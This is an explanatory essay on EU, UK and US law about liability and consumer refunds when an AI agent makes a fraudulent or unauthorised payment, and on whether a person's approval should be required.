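Under the EU directive now in force, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If she denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. Even then, a record that her card or login was used is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment.

In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, further strengthened the customer's position. Its press release on the judgment, *Payment services* (2026), describes a Polish bank customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and he took about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

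The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money after refunding it, but it has to prove the gross negligence.

A customer in the employee's position would benefit from this ruling if the agent's payment went beyond what she had consented to. The bank might later claim that giving an agent her password was grossly negligent, but that would be harder to claim if the agent had used a delegated token that the bank had issued. The directive also gives banks a reason to ask for a fresh check, because a customer who hasn't acted fraudulently bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank didn't require strong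 authentication.

After a fresh approval, the dispute is about whether she consented. She approved the account number on her screen only because she believed it was the builder's. Banks usually treat such payments as authorised, and the directive provides no general refund for deceived payers.

Under the planned Payment Services Regulation, banks would have 15 business days to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, subject to conditions. Customers deceived by someone posing as a builder wouldn't get that refund. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A European Parliament committee backed it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026).

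The regulation would also require banks to check the payee's name against the receiving account for every transfer. This would do more to prevent this loss, because a mismatch could expose the fraudster before the money left. But if the agent can dismiss the mismatch warning, the employee may never see it, so the bank would need to send it to her directly.

### Reimbursement in the UK

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Vulnerable customers generally have stronger protection.

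A customer who approved the payment with a passkey can therefore still claim reimbursement, whereas in the United States she probably could not. Her approval may even help her claim, because the reimbursement rules cover consumers who were deceived into paying. If she had only given her agent a mandate and never seen the payment, the fraudster would have deceived the agent, and her bank could argue that the mandate authorised the payment and that nobody deceived her. She could reply that she had agreed to pay only the builder, so the payment was unauthorised. RUSI's example of a small business whose agent pays a doctored invoice raises the same doubt.

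HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation from July 2026, accepts that the UK's payment regulations predate AI and may not fully suit agents. It asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow had found no government response by mid-November.

### Claims against the agent's provider

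If the bank refuses to pay, the employee could make a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin sees most of the legal risk in such claims, because the payment statutes don't settle disputes between a user and her agent's provider. Courts would have to apply general legal principles and look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

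Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching all of a traveller's instructions but leaves her one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the provider could answer that she never mentioned a minimum connection time. A passkey signature on her instructions would show what she wrote, but it wouldn't settle whether they implied that condition.

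A provider is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They describe strict liability, which would hold whoever deploys an agent liable even without carelessness, as an open question. They warn that such liability could deter people from using agents unless companies have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

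### Is a verified human mandatory anywhere?

EU payment law comes closest to a general requirement. It mandates strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, but doesn't cover actions such as publishing software or sending a medical file.

NIST's identity guidelines bind US federal agencies but not private banks. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence also has a project on agent identity, which began with the February 2026 concept paper and is at an earlier stage. NIST plans to produce blog posts, an online resource hub and publications from the project. A court might eventually consult that guidance when deciding whether a security procedure was reasonable, but it won't itself create a duty to have a human approve anything.

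The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, includes an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Chargeflow's summary, the provider would have to let each consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a set price, or none. If the provider had a conflict of interest, such as payment from a merchant, the agent would have to disclose it and get the consumer's confirmation regardless of that choice.

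This would make confirmation mandatory in only one situation. It wouldn't apply to financial services, so it wouldn't cover the $5,000 bank transfer. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council haven't taken positions yet.

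US officials have shown less interest in new rules. In September 2026, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said this was not the time for laws on agents, though he warned companies against using agents to escape blame. Some companies ask for approval anyway. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, requires users to approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. OpenAI also plans to offer pre-approved purchases but has not said when.

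### Protection or blame

Supporters of verified approval argue that better evidence protects honest users. If the employee had approved the builder's real account number and someone changed it afterwards, transaction binding would let her prove that she never approved the fraudster's number. Goodwin advises providers to record what a user reviewed and authorised, and when, because a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough. In a dispute, that record can help either side.

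Critics answer that companies tend to treat a successful check as proof that the customer is at fault. Their concern has some precedent. In 2010, researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that a thief could use a stolen bank card with the wrong PIN and still get a receipt recording the PIN as verified. A victim who complained would have had to dispute that record.

Whether a fresh approval helps the employee depends partly on her chance of a refund without it. Suppose she has a 60% chance of recovering her $5,000 under the mandate alone, and no chance once she has approved the payment. Without a prompt, her expected loss is 40% of $5,000, or $2,000. If she responds to an ordinary prompt as Hossain's volunteers did, she approves the fraud 55% of the time, and her expected loss rises to $2,750. The prompt stops almost half of the frauds but leaves her worse off, because she bears the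 full loss from the rest. With a summary of the consequences, she approves only 24% of the frauds, and her expected loss falls to $1,200.

On these assumptions, the payer gains from the prompt only if she is more likely to catch the fraud with it than to get a refund without it. If the law requires the bank to refund deceived payers whether or not they saw a prompt, the prompt can only help her. The bank then has a reason to make the prompt clearer, because it pays for her mistakes.

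Groups that disagree about agents in general come close to agreeing that consumers should keep their protections. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that regulation meant for humans will slow agents down. It also asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed, according to Chargeflow. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of Congress to reject "safe harbors", which protect companies from liability, because they shift the cost of misconduct to the people it hurts.

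### Choosing a rule

Regulators could set an assurance level for each type of action. For example, they could require IAL2 proofing, an AAL2 login and transaction binding whenever an agent pays more than $1,000 to a new recipient. Customers of careless banks would benefit most, and every bank would know what to do. But regulators would have to revise the rule whenever a technique failed, and the common passkey algorithm may soon fail. A bank that met the standard could also use its compliance as a defence, even if its approval prompts worked very badly.

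A test of results would reduce that problem. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose grading financial agents by how much they do alone. At one of the five tiers, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. A bank cannot claim to operate at a given tier if its logs show "reflexive acceptance". Regulators could also have banks send customers harmless test requests to see how often customers refuse them. According to Hsu and colleagues, US banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk does not cover agents.

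Another option is to decide who pays for losses and let firms choose how to verify approvals. The UK's reimbursement rules do this for bank transfers. Waters (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed something similar in the US Congress, but only for members of the uniformed services. The amendment would extend Regulation E's protection to transfers that a fraudster induced the consumer to make. It would also narrow the exclusion for furnished access so that it applies only when the consumer gave access to "a natural person". Giving a password to an AI agent would therefore no longer be enough to lose protection.

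If the employee were in the armed forces and reported the fraud promptly, she would lose at most $50. Her bank and the fraudster's bank would split the other $4,950, paying $2,475 each. The amendment would also let the CFPB require certain firms that help carry out transfers to share the loss equally with the banks. If the agent's provider counted as one of these firms, the three would pay $1,650 each. This would give the provider a direct reason to defend against prompt injection, which neither bank can do for it.

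Liability also has a downside for honest customers, because a bank that pays for fraud losses has a reason to block anything suspicious. The National Consumer Law Center, which favours strong consumer protection, reports that complaints about account closures have more than doubled since 2017. In 2022, the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to over a million people whose accounts it had improperly frozen or closed. A liability rule would therefore need a deadline for releasing blocked money and a way for customers to appeal.

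Payment networks can act faster than legislators, through their contracts with banks and merchants. Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 require an agent's provider to verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before the agent stores a card or acts on payment instructions, which must have an expiry date. The rules also make the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes, according to Chargeflow. This is close to what critics fear, because the cardholder passes one identity check and is then responsible for whatever the agent does.

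But Visa's rules can't take away legal rights. The CFPB says that network rules less protective than Regulation E don't change a bank's obligations, so a debit card holder keeps whatever protection the regulation gives her. Visa's clause may matter more where the law is unclear, as it often is for agents. Network rules also don't protect someone whose agent sends an ordinary bank transfer.

For payments, making the firms liable looks like the better starting point, because they control the prompts, name checks and delays, while the payer can only be attentive. But a refund can't undo a leaked medical file or a malicious software release, so the argument for requiring a person with authority to approve the exact action first is stronger in those cases, even though some approvals will be wrong.
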